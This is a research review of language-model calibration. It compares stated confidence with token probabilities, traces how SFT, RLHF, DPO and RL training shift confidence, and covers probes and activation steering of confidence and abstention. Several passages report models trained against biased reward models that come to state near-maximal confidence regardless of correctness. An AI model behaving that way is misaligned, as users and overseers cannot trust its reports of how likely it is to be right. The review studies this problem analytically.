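*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) turns this into an argument about whole models. If a model is overconfident, multiplying all of its probabilities above some threshold by a factor $s$ slightly below 1, and rescaling the rest so the total remains 1, lowers the loss. Training that can make this simple adjustment will keep making it until the loss stops falling, at which point the model is calibrated at that threshold. This is weaker than a low ECE, which covers every level of confidence.

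The argument holds only for data like the training data. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends it from single tokens to the meanings of whole answers and adds the condition that the model must be able to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Long reasoning can break that condition, because the model may be unable to predict where the reasoning will lead. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, though it doesn't rule it out.

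These conditions help explain why SFT has mixed effects. Xie et al. and Yaldiz et al. trained on questions much like those in their tests, where cross-entropy should help. Instruction tuning on a small set of chat replies teaches a model to predict what a good reply looks like, which is a different task from estimating whether an exam answer is right. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found no consistent direction. Across 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure, SFT made confidence worse at ranking answers by quality in 112 and better in 104. Some of the models weren't really attempting the task before SFT, so the paper also compared the first epoch with the last. Ranking got worse in 110 combinations, but only two of those changes were statistically significant.

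### Why a correctness reward favors certainty

A correctness reward treats the same yes/no questions quite differently. If the model samples "yes" with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.$$

The expected reward rises linearly with $q$, so it is highest at $q = 1$. If "yes" is correct 70% of the time, a calibrated model that says "yes" at that rate is right in 58% of cases, while a model that always says "yes" is right in 70%. Reinforcement learning therefore rewards the model for becoming certain of its best guess, however weak that guess is.

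Ma and colleagues give a more general version, known as mode collapse. For a question $x$, let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability of a complete response $y$, and let $\mathcal{Y}^+$ be the set of correct responses. With a reward of 1 for each correct response and 0 for the others, the expected reward is

$$J = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}^+} \pi(y \mid x).$$

$J$ is linear in the probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of all probability distributions, where one response has probability 1 and all others have 0. For this distribution to be optimal, that response must be correct.

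The paper states that every optimum is collapsed, but its proof shows only that a collapsed model is one optimum. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten correct responses also earns a reward of 1, so any tendency to collapse must come from the way training proceeds rather than from the objective. GRPO can cause collapse by chance, since a correct response that happens to come up more often gets more reinforcement.

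At any of these optima, the model is certain and right, so it isn't overconfident on that question. It becomes overconfident when its certainty carries over to questions it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that this will happen, because a network's probabilities change smoothly between similar questions, while the correct answer can change abruptly.

The proof also assumes that the objective has no entropy term, meaning no bonus for spreading probability over many responses. Such a bonus would make the even spread better than the collapsed model. Many RLHF runs use a related penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the optimum is

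$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $r(y)$ is the expected reward. If the starting model is calibrated and gives "yes" 70%, the trained model gives it 78% at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty limits the overconfidence without removing it. In this simple case, questions also keep their order of confidence, which may be part of the reason why a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the RLHF model that Kadavath and colleagues tested. Yaldiz and colleagues left the penalty out of their GRPO runs, as many recent projects do.

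### Reward models that prefer confident statements

A correctness reward ignores stated confidence, but the reward model in RLHF can react to the statement itself.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* using RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse reply. They made two copies of a reply and added a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the reply was the worse of its pair. When the better reply had the low score and the worse reply had the high one, the models chose the worse reply much more often than without scores. A DPO model, which can serve as a reward model because its probabilities imply a preference between replies, had the same bias.

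To test whether the reward model's bias reaches the trained model, Leng and colleagues used that reward model in two PPO runs on Llama-3-8B. In one run, no prompt included a request for a confidence score. In the other, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the bias could act on the scores directly.

| Llama-3-8B on CommonsenseQA, answering directly | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
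|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.93 | 0.589 |
| PPO without confidence prompts | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.94 | 0.582 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 0.222 | 1.00 | 0.511 |

After the second run, the model gave nearly every answer the top score, much like Model A. The same happened on the other five tests, where AUROC ended between 0.50 and 0.52. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias can cause stated overconfidence, at least in this model. The effect was weaker in a Mistral model.

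The evidence that ordinary PPO harms stated confidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper's text describes higher expected calibration error (ECE) after PPO, but for Llama-3-8B, ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons, mostly because accuracy rose. For Mistral, ECE rose in most comparisons, but by less than 0.02 each time.

Preference training can also affect token confidence. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, found ECEs of 14% to 20% on multiple-choice questions in models trained on preferences. They attribute this to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, the trained model favors it by more than 70%, and this tendency to favor one option carries over to multiple-choice answers. The DPO loss makes this plausible. For a pair that appears once in the data, the loss keeps falling as the model favors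 the preferred reply more strongly, with no minimum at 70%. If the data contained many people's votes on the same pair, the loss would be lowest when the model's preference matched the actual share.

### How much the answers changed underneath

Comparisons of training stages show that accuracy and calibration can change separately. After post-training, GPT-4 was much less calibrated but had about the same exam score, and SFT improved Qwen3-4B's confidence on TriviaQA while slightly lowering its accuracy. But a model can change many of its answers and still get a similar score. GPT-4's score rose by 0.3 points, and post-training could have done this by correcting 26.3% of the answers and making 26.0% wrong.

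Even if a model gave the same answers before and after post-training, the cause of any change in its confidence would be unclear, because the same updates affected both. The two PPO runs on Llama-3-8B are more informative because they differ only in whether some prompts asked for a confidence score. Including those prompts pushed stated confidence to the maximum, while accuracy differed by about 3 points at most. The accuracy differences could be noise or a side effect of training the confidence. Determining which would require a method that applies the confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence.

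## Comparing stated confidence with token probabilities

Researchers can also compare a trained model's stated confidence with its token probabilities on the same answers. If the answers with low stated confidence aren't the ones with low token probabilities, the two measures can't both be simple readouts of the same uncertainty.

### The 2023 result and later tests

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models and found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for its probabilities. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 0.350 and 0.445. Asking GPT-4 for four guesses, each with a probability, and keeping the most probable one lowered the TruthfulQA error to 0.198. Several later studies used stated confidence because of its better calibration.

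Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with sampling agreement rather than token probabilities, which many of the companies did not provide. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the share of the most common one as the "probability". The graded answers could also differ between the two measures, because the stated confidence came with a guess from a single reply.

Stated confidence also did worse at ranking answers than at calibration. The study measured ranking by starting with the questions a model was most confident about, gradually adding the rest, and averaging the accuracy along the way. On TriviaQA, Claude 1 scored 0.839 with stated confidence and 0.915 with sampling agreement, and Llama-2-70B-Chat scored 0.793 and 0.865. ChatGPT's two scores were almost equal. Part of the difference may come from how accurate the answers were, since more accurate answers also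 raise this score.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* used real token probabilities from six open models on MMLU and found the reverse, with token confidence better calibrated than stated percentages. Expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.22 for token confidence and 0.61 for stated percentages in the instruction-tuned versions, compared with 0.06 and 0.39 in the base versions.

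Much of that gap comes from the design of the test. The models rated each of the four options separately, so the ratings for one question didn't have to add up to 100%, as the token probabilities must. With one way of asking, they added up to about 315% on average, or 79% per option. Only one option in four is correct, so the average rating was 54 percentage points too high. Ratings of the chosen answer alone would probably look better. Kim and Kang point out that the choice of measure can change which signal looks better even when the answers are the same.

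### How weakly the two signals agree

A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can agree even when both are badly calibrated. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this agreement in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the paper compared the rating with the probability of the chosen option.

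The first analysis used the averages of stated confidence and token probability for each combination of task, model and prompt. These averages were essentially uncorrelated among instruction-tuned models ($r = -0.005$) and weakly correlated among base models (0.26). With all models pooled, the correlation was 0.48, at least partly because instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on both measures.

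These correlations between averages can't show whether a model gives lower ratings to the particular questions on which its token confidence is low. Question by question, the correlation averaged only 0.135. It was slightly higher for instruction-tuned models (0.172) than for base models (0.118), though the difference was not statistically significant. The near-zero aggregate correlation is therefore poor evidence that instruction tuning disconnects the two signals. There is better evidence that tuning raises confidence too far. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.287 in the tuned models and 0.191 in the base models, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) also found that instruction tuning raised confidence without a matching gain in accuracy.

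The weak correlation seems to come largely from saturation. If nearly all the ratings are 9 or 10 and nearly all the token probabilities are close to 1, there is little variation to correlate. In a regression, the mean and spread of the scores predicted agreement more consistently than model family or version did. Ratings that varied more were better correlated with token confidence but further from it in value. Telling the models to base their ratings on their final-layer probabilities did not significantly help.

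Noise in the ratings also limits the correlation, but not enough to explain a value of 0.135. When Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B rate the same answers in two runs, the ratings correlated at 0.63. By a standard formula, ratings with that reliability can correlate with any other measure at no more than $\sqrt{0.63}$, or about 0.79.

Among older OpenAI models, stated confidence agreed more closely with token probabilities in the later, more heavily trained versions. *Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) measured the rank correlation between the two on five multiple-choice tests. The correlation was close to zero for an early GPT-3 model, 0.13 to 0.19 for its instruction-tuned successor, 0.25 to 0.40 for a version trained with RLHF, and 0.35 to 0.47 for GPT-4. Because these models also differ in general ability, post-training may not be the cause. But the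 trend is hard to reconcile with a rule that post-training reduces the agreement.

### Does stated confidence predict what the model will do?

If stated confidence follows token confidence only loosely, it may track something else, such as the model's readiness to stand by its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this with a design borrowed from animal experiments in which a rat makes a choice and then decides whether to wait for its reward.

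The model first answers a question. In a separate call, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be right. The rating is either one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or a number from 0 to 100. In a later call, the model either commits to the answer, which then goes to a fictitious user, or abstains, which replaces the answer with "I don't know". The rating prompt does not mention this decision.

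Four models answered questions without reasoning first. The questions came from SimpleQA, a factual test converted to multiple choice with four options, and from the science and engineering parts of MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. Kumaran computed token confidence from the option probabilities, using a temperature fitted on separate questions. The table shows how well the ten-label ratings and token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

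| Model | SimpleQA, stated AUROC | SimpleQA, token AUROC | MMLU-Pro, stated AUROC | MMLU-Pro, token AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Token confidence predicted correctness better than stated confidence in all eight comparisons, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.53 to 0.65 for stated confidence. Stated confidence also added very little to token confidence. In a regression that used every signal to predict correctness, token confidence alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variance, while the unique contribution of stated confidence had a median of 2%. Token confidence also had much lower ECEs, but that comparison is unfair because only token confidence had a fitted temperature.

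Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would abstain. Kumaran defines the decision–truth gap as

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

The gap was positive in all eight cases for the ten-label ratings, with a median of 0.13 and a maximum of 0.26. The median gap for token confidence was 0.02. The standard prompt included an instruction to be cautious, so Kumaran repeated the test with a neutral prompt. GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the difference between the ratings and token confidence remained.

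The gap also appeared in four models that reason before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode. It was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, with a median of 0.16. But token confidence was no longer better than stated confidence at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four of the seven combinations where token confidence was available. For Gemini 3 Flash, token confidence was better on the two easier tests and worse on the two harder ones. This fits the earlier evidence that reasoning models have often settled on an answer before they write it.

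### A simple threshold as an alternative explanation

The gap can be positive even when stated confidence measures only correctness. Suppose Model C from the first section abstains whenever it reports 40%. Its confidence then predicts abstention perfectly (AUROC 1) but predicts correctness less well (AUROC 0.79). The gap is 0.21, even though the reports are perfectly calibrated and the model simply acts on them.

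To test this explanation, Kumaran used token confidence as a stand-in for the model's evidence about correctness. He fitted a straight line predicting stated confidence from token confidence and kept the residual, the part of each rating the line did not explain. He argued that the residual should predict neither correctness nor abstention if ratings are just evidence plus random error, but should predict abstention only if ratings also contain a readiness to commit.

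For the models that answered directly, what remained of stated confidence after removing token confidence predicted abstention with an average AUROC of 0.66, but its AUROC for correctness was 0.47, slightly below chance. What remained of token confidence after removing stated confidence predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). Controlling for the difficulty of the SimpleQA questions changed the result very little.

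This test doesn't fully settle what the residual reflects. If the model decides whether to abstain by applying a threshold to the rating itself, an error that lowers the rating also makes the model more likely to abstain. The residual would then predict abstention but not correctness, as Kumaran found. The test does count against errors that affect only the rating. The residual could still reflect a readiness to commit that is unrelated to the truth, or a mistaken estimate of correctness that the model uses for both the rating and the decision. In either case, the rating gives users a poor guide to correctness.

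### The state after the answer

Kumaran also examined the activations of Gemma 4 31B immediately after its answer, before any mention of abstaining. A linear probe on these activations predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with only 0.66. At the end of the question, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Gemma 3 27B gave similar results after the answer, at 0.95 and 0.64.

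Some of this contrast is unsurprising. The model computes its decision from much the same text, while correctness depends on facts that the model may not have, and a probe can't recover facts that are missing from the activations.

The steering experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the model's activations directly. Kumaran took the average difference between Gemma 4's activations for highly rated and poorly rated answers and removed the component it shared with the corresponding direction for token confidence. He then added the remaining direction to the activations at the point where the model decides whether to answer or abstain. Steering toward low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often, while steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, probably because the model normally abstained on only about 15% of questions. Steering along the direction specific to token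 confidence also changed the decision, so neither signal controls it alone.

The answers were already fixed when the steering began, so this experiment can't show whether steering confidence would have changed them. It does suggest that if confidence training changes the state behind both the rating and the decision to answer, a model could withhold more or fewer answers even if the answers themselves stay the same. A test that forces the model to answer would miss this effect.

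### Reports that ignore the answer

A model's confidence rating can be a poor guide to correctness because the model barely uses the answer when it produces the rating. Seo and colleagues found this answer-independence when they gave models different answers to the same question. When they replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens, the untrained models still reported high confidence.

Their remedy, ADVICE, is a form of fine-tuning that contrasts a right and a wrong answer to the same question. They started with 4,000 trivia questions, kept those that the model answered correctly, and sampled a wrong answer to each from the same model. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the model's mean reported confidence in the right and the wrong answer, and let $D$ be the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different the two distributions over confidence levels are. The loss is

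$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \max(0,\, 0.6 - D) + \max\bigl(0,\, 1 - (\mu_+ - \mu_-)\bigr) + \bigl|1 - (\mu_+ + \mu_-)\bigr|.$$

The first term is ordinary next-token training on the right answer, to preserve the model's abilities. The second pushes the two distributions apart, and the third makes sure the right answer gets the higher confidence. The last makes the two confidences add up to 100%, so a model that can't tell the answers apart should report 50% for both.

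Unlike the Brier score, this loss is not a proper scoring rule. If a model picks the right answer from a pair 70% of the time, the loss is lowest when it reports 100% for its pick and 0% for the other answer, rather than 70% and 30%. Calibration still improved with only one or two thousand training examples per model.

ADVICE lowered Gemma 2 9B's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.219 to 0.062 and raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.77. On LogiQA, a logic test not used in training, ECE fell from 0.391 to 0.119, but AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.58. The model therefore became less overconfident on unfamiliar questions but only slightly better at spotting its errors. After training, its confidence also dropped sharply when padding replaced the answer, so its confidence reports had become more dependent on the answer.

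Seo and colleagues conclude that answer-independence is a primary cause of overconfidence, but their own comparison with ConfTuner weakens that claim. ConfTuner trains the confidence tokens with a version of the Brier score and does not contrast pairs of answers, yet for Gemma 2 9B it reached higher AUROCs than their method on both TriviaQA (0.83) and LogiQA (0.71). Making confidence reports depend more on the answer is therefore apparently not the only way to improve them.

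Accuracy changed little under ADVICE. Gemma's accuracy changed by at most about 1 point on three tests, while Llama 3.1 8B gained about 3 points on two of them. Because its loss also trains the model on correct answers, ADVICE does not train confidence alone.

### The same answer, attributed to the model or the user

Stated confidence can also depend on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, six open models rated their confidence in the same answers to MMLU questions, once with the answer in the model's own turn and once with it in the user's. On average, stated percentages were 18 points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, and ratings in words, converted to numbers, were 27 points higher. For stated percentages, the difference ranged from under 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 35 in Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2 also gave higher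 ratings to answers in its own turn, by 11 points for percentages and 22 for words.

The researchers placed each of the four options in the model's turn, one at a time, so most of the answers presented as the model's own were ones it would not have chosen. The higher ratings therefore can't simply reflect a preference for the model's most likely answer. The question's wording also differed slightly ("your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other), so the answer's position may not explain the whole effect.

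The result is also the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, which would have raised confidence in the user's answers. The paper recommends presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for a confidence rating, which reduced overconfidence without any training. Like the earlier prompting results, the experiment only hints that confidence can be trained separately from answers, because it didn't change the models' weights.

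### Six models and three exam answers

A small case study suggests that some apparent confidence in an answer is a habit of the particular model. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each one to its author, aged 17, 28 or 45. Five models were at or near the frontier in mid-2026, and the sixth was the older GPT-4o.

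With no further context, Claude Fable 5 matched 94% of the answers correctly and reported an average confidence of 67%. DeepSeek V4 matched 23% correctly, less than the one third expected from guessing, but reported an average confidence of 88%, so a user comparing the two by stated confidence would have trusted the less accurate model.

Within each model, confidence was also a poor guide to correctness. The correlation between the two was weakly positive for Claude Fable 5 (0.12), close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, where it reached −0.27. Based on the means and spreads Lee reports for the four matching conditions, the choice of model accounts for about 60% of the variance in stated confidence. Correctness accounts for at most about 7% within any one model.

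Those percentages may not carry over to other tasks. Lee chose the three texts because their style is misleading. For example, the youngest author wrote the most formal one. All of the more than 3,000 scored responses concern these three texts, so a correlation within a model depends largely on which text it rates most confidently. Lee did not measure token probabilities, so the same models may have contained a better signal.

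### Why disagreement is not proof of separability

The correlation between a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities doesn't show whether training could change stated confidence alone. Both could come from a single internal estimate and still be almost uncorrelated. If a model rounds every estimate above 60% to "9 out of 10", for example, its ratings lose most of the variation that its token probabilities keep. Retraining the estimate would then change both, and perhaps the answers as well. Even if a model's ratings match its token probabilities exactly, it might still learn to report 20 points less on every answer.

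ADVICE changed reported confidence a great deal and accuracy only slightly, which supports separability much more directly than a correlation of 0.135 does.

Disagreement between the two signals also doesn't show which one is wrong. Kumar and colleagues give two examples from GPT-4. Asked where one would be concerned about finding a cavity, it chose "teeth" with a token confidence of 0.69 but rated itself very certain, which seems more sensible. Asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", it chose "school" with a token confidence of 0.99 but rated itself not certain. School may be clearly the best option, which is what token confidence measures, even though the question has no definite answer for a language model.

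Stated confidence and token probabilities can also both be wrong at once. On one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, involving humorous edits of names, accuracy was fairly low but the two signals agreed unusually well. The researchers suggest that confidence on this task may track how familiar a name looks, whether or not the choice is right.

A developer can't fix stated confidence just by training it to match token confidence. This might help in models that answer directly, because their token confidence is usually the better guide to correctness, but it could teach a reasoning model to report near-certainty whenever its reasoning reaches a clear conclusion, even a wrong one.

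## Measuring and changing confidence inside the model

Researchers can't tell from a model's outputs whether its answers and its stated confidence come from one internal estimate or two. If they have access to the weights, they can look for such estimates inside the model and try to change them.

### Probes and steering

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, the activation vector $h$, which carries information about the text so far. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this vector has about 4,000 entries.

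A linear probe estimates a quantity, such as the chance that an answer is right, from a weighted sum of the model's activations, $\hat y = w \cdot h + b$. Researchers fit the weights $w$ on examples where they know the quantity. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) makes a similar distinction between reading a model's internal state and predicting its behavior.

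Activation steering, which Kumaran used to study abstention, tests whether a direction affects the output. It adds a vector $v$, the average activations of high-confidence examples minus those of low-confidence ones, while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. Steering doesn't change the weights, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

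A probe can be better calibrated than a model's stated confidence without containing more information. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence, but both had an AUROC of about 0.76. Forecasts stated at 93% were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% were right 44% of the time. A fixed rescaling of the stated confidence could probably have corrected most of this overconfidence.

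### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They had each model answer every question 50 times and measured its accuracy on that question as the share of correct answers. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe predicted this accuracy with a correlation of 0.80, using activations from before the model began its answer. They used a separate prompt to have the model rate its chance of answering each question correctly, without trying to answer it, and a second probe predicted that rating.

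They compared the two probes' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, had already found that a single direction governs how uncertain a model sounds, and that this correlates only moderately with how much the meaning of its answers varies.

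To build a steering vector, Miao and Ungar asked the model to rate its confidence on the same questions under 11 instructions, some of which told it to assume it was probably wrong. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B's mean stated confidence was 45% without steering. Adding a vector three quarters as long as an average activation raised it to 86%, and subtracting the same vector lowered it to 18%. A vector built from MATH also changed confidence ratings on trivia and general knowledge questions. But the instructions produced much of the variation in confidence, so the vector may partly represent following a request to be cautious rather than self-assessment.

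Miao and Ungar then steered each rating toward the accuracy that the probe predicted for that question. This cut ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama and from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral. The answers came from a separate run, so the steering couldn't affect them. As with the classifiers attached to frozen models, the new information came from a predictor trained on right and wrong answers, and steering only made the model state that prediction.

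### Solving and rating in one response

Getting the answer and the confidence in a single response is more convenient than using separate runs. Miao and Ungar also tested a joint prompt, which asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem. This time they computed the confidence direction as the average for high-confidence examples minus the average for low-confidence ones, and the accuracy direction in the same way from high-accuracy and low-accuracy examples. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 under the joint prompt.

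They call this the "reasoning contamination effect", though the written reasoning can't have influenced the rating, because the rating came first. The difference must come from how the model processes the two prompts.

Steering confidence under the joint prompt also reduced accuracy, and stronger steering reduced it more. This counts against full separability, where steering would change the stated number but not the solution. A possible reason is that, at a cosine of −0.63, pushing the activations one unit toward high confidence also moves them 0.63 units away from the pattern associated with correct answers.

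There are other possible explanations. The model's stated confidence is in its context when it solves the problem, so a different number could change the solution even if the internal signals were separate. The size of the added vectors may also have disrupted the solution. In the confidence-only experiments, Miao and Ungar tried vectors up to twice as long as an average activation, and adding a vector that long might do harm in almost any direction. Testing random vectors of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

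In all three cases, an attempt to change confidence also changes the answer. But training could teach the model to change its computation only where it writes its confidence, instead of adding the same vector throughout a response.

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) steered three models along a direction associated with correct answers, which improved both accuracy and calibration. This would therefore be the wrong direction to use for changing confidence alone.

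### Why right angles don't establish independence

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles, which *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) calls the default condition of such spaces. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.017 for the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B. A cosine below 0.04 is therefore close to what chance would produce, and doesn't show that the model has a special mechanism for keeping the two signals separate.

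Probe weights also depend on how the activations are correlated. Suppose two entries in the vector, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If accuracy equals $x_1$ and confidence equals $x_2$, the ideal probe weights are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The cosine between these weights is 0, even though accuracy and confidence are strongly correlated.

Differences between averages give the opposite impression on the same data. Examples with a high $x_1$ also tend to have a high $x_2$, so the two directions are proportional to $(1, 0.9)$ and $(0.9, 1)$. Their cosine is

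$$\frac{0.9 + 0.9}{1 + 0.81} \approx 0.99.$$

The choice of method may therefore partly explain why Miao and Ungar's two results for separate prompts differ, since the value below 0.04 came from probe weights and the +0.26 came from differences between averages.

Their appendix partly answers this objection by using ten directions for each quantity instead of one. The accuracy directions explained at most 5.6% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with 81% in the example above. Removing the accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. Removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%, so there was some overlap in some layers. This is good evidence that stated confidence in Qwen2.5-7B contains little of the available information about accuracy, but it doesn't show that changing one signal would leave the other unchanged.

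*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives some theoretical reason to expect that a model's confidence might be changed independently of its answers. In its theorem and numerical example, intervening on one feature affects others less when the features' directions overlap less. But later layers can still combine two perpendicular signals.

In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models that often propose an answer several times while reasoning. They had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal, and used the ratings to compute a confidence direction. They computed a commitment direction by comparing the last proposal in each response with earlier ones.

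The confidence and commitment directions had an average cosine of only 0.028, but steering along either one changed the probability that the model would backtrack with a word such as "Wait" or "But" by about the same amount. The table gives the difference in each outcome between positive and negative steering, using the best direction and layer for that outcome.

| Model | Backtracking probability, confidence direction | Backtracking probability, commitment direction | Stated confidence (0–9), confidence direction | Stated confidence (0–9), commitment direction |
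|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The influence was mostly one-way, since the commitment direction had much less effect on stated confidence. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't represent this difference.

Cheng and colleagues also steered toward high confidence from the start of each response, at a tenth of the strength used in the table. Responses became 8% to 20% shorter, and average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Olmo's accuracy on the AIME 2026 competition dropped from 80.8% to 75.8%, though AIME has only 30 problems. Starting the steering after the model had written 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy in Olmo and Qwen. A likely reason is that confidence affects whether a reasoning model checks its work, so raising it early can remove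 checks that would have caught an error.

These models, with 32 billion parameters, are also the largest in any of the steering experiments, many of which used models with 3 to 8 billion.

### When the model computes its confidence

If a model answers before stating its confidence, the stated confidence can depend on the answer without affecting it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues investigated when the confidence is computed, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Their evidence suggests that the model evaluates its answer automatically after giving it and retrieves the result later, rather than evaluating the answer only when asked for a rating.

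The key position is the line break right after the answer. A language model's activations there can't depend on later text, including a request for a rating. Steering at the line break still changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35, which suggests that the information moves from the line break to the colon. Steering one token after the line break had no effect.

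They then copied the activations at the line break from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had less effect, so disruption from inserting foreign activations can't fully explain the change.

They also blocked parts of the model's attention, which takes in information from earlier tokens. With a short prompt, about 10% of ratings changed when the final colon could not attend to the question and answer, the same as in a control. About 21% changed when it could not attend to the line break. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect beyond the control, perhaps because the information also traveled through the many tokens in between. The stored signal is therefore probably the main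 route but not the only one. Most of the results also held in Qwen2.5-7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small 24B.

Steering just before the answer did not affect the rating. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variance in ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Both results suggest the model evaluates its answer separately, rather than reporting how probable the answer was.

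This is encouraging for separating confidence from answers in responses that put the answer first, because a change made after the answer can't alter it. Training is less precise because the same weights process the tokens before and after the answer, so an update that improves the evaluation could still change later answers.

Token confidence is computed at the same time as the answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, gave models simple visual choices, such as which of two patches had more contrast. They measured the difference between the two answers' scores, $\ell_A - \ell_B$. Its sign determines the choice and its size determines the confidence. Among equally difficult images, choices were more accurate when the size of the difference was larger.

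Temperature scaling only multiplies this difference by a positive number, so it never changes a choice. Training can also add a constant to the difference, which can reverse close choices.

### Steering confidence and the decision to answer

In a four-phase study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether models use their confidence. In the first phase, the models answered four-option factual questions and rated their answers in a separate step. In the second, they answered the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In the third, the researchers steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. In the fourth, they told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold.

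Steering greatly changed how often Gemma abstained. It abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% under the strongest low-confidence steering, and 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering. From the strongest low-confidence steering to the strongest high-confidence steering, accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Right answers rose from about 20% to 50% of all questions, and wrong answers rose from about 14% to 43%.

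The added steering vector was at most 6% of the usual size of the activations, so general disruption is a less likely explanation here than in Miao and Ungar's experiment. However, the vector came from comparing cases where the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with cases where that preference was slight. It may represent both confidence and a preference for answering, which would make the effect on abstention less surprising. The fall in accuracy doesn't show that steering changed individual answers, because the model also attempted questions it would otherwise have declined.

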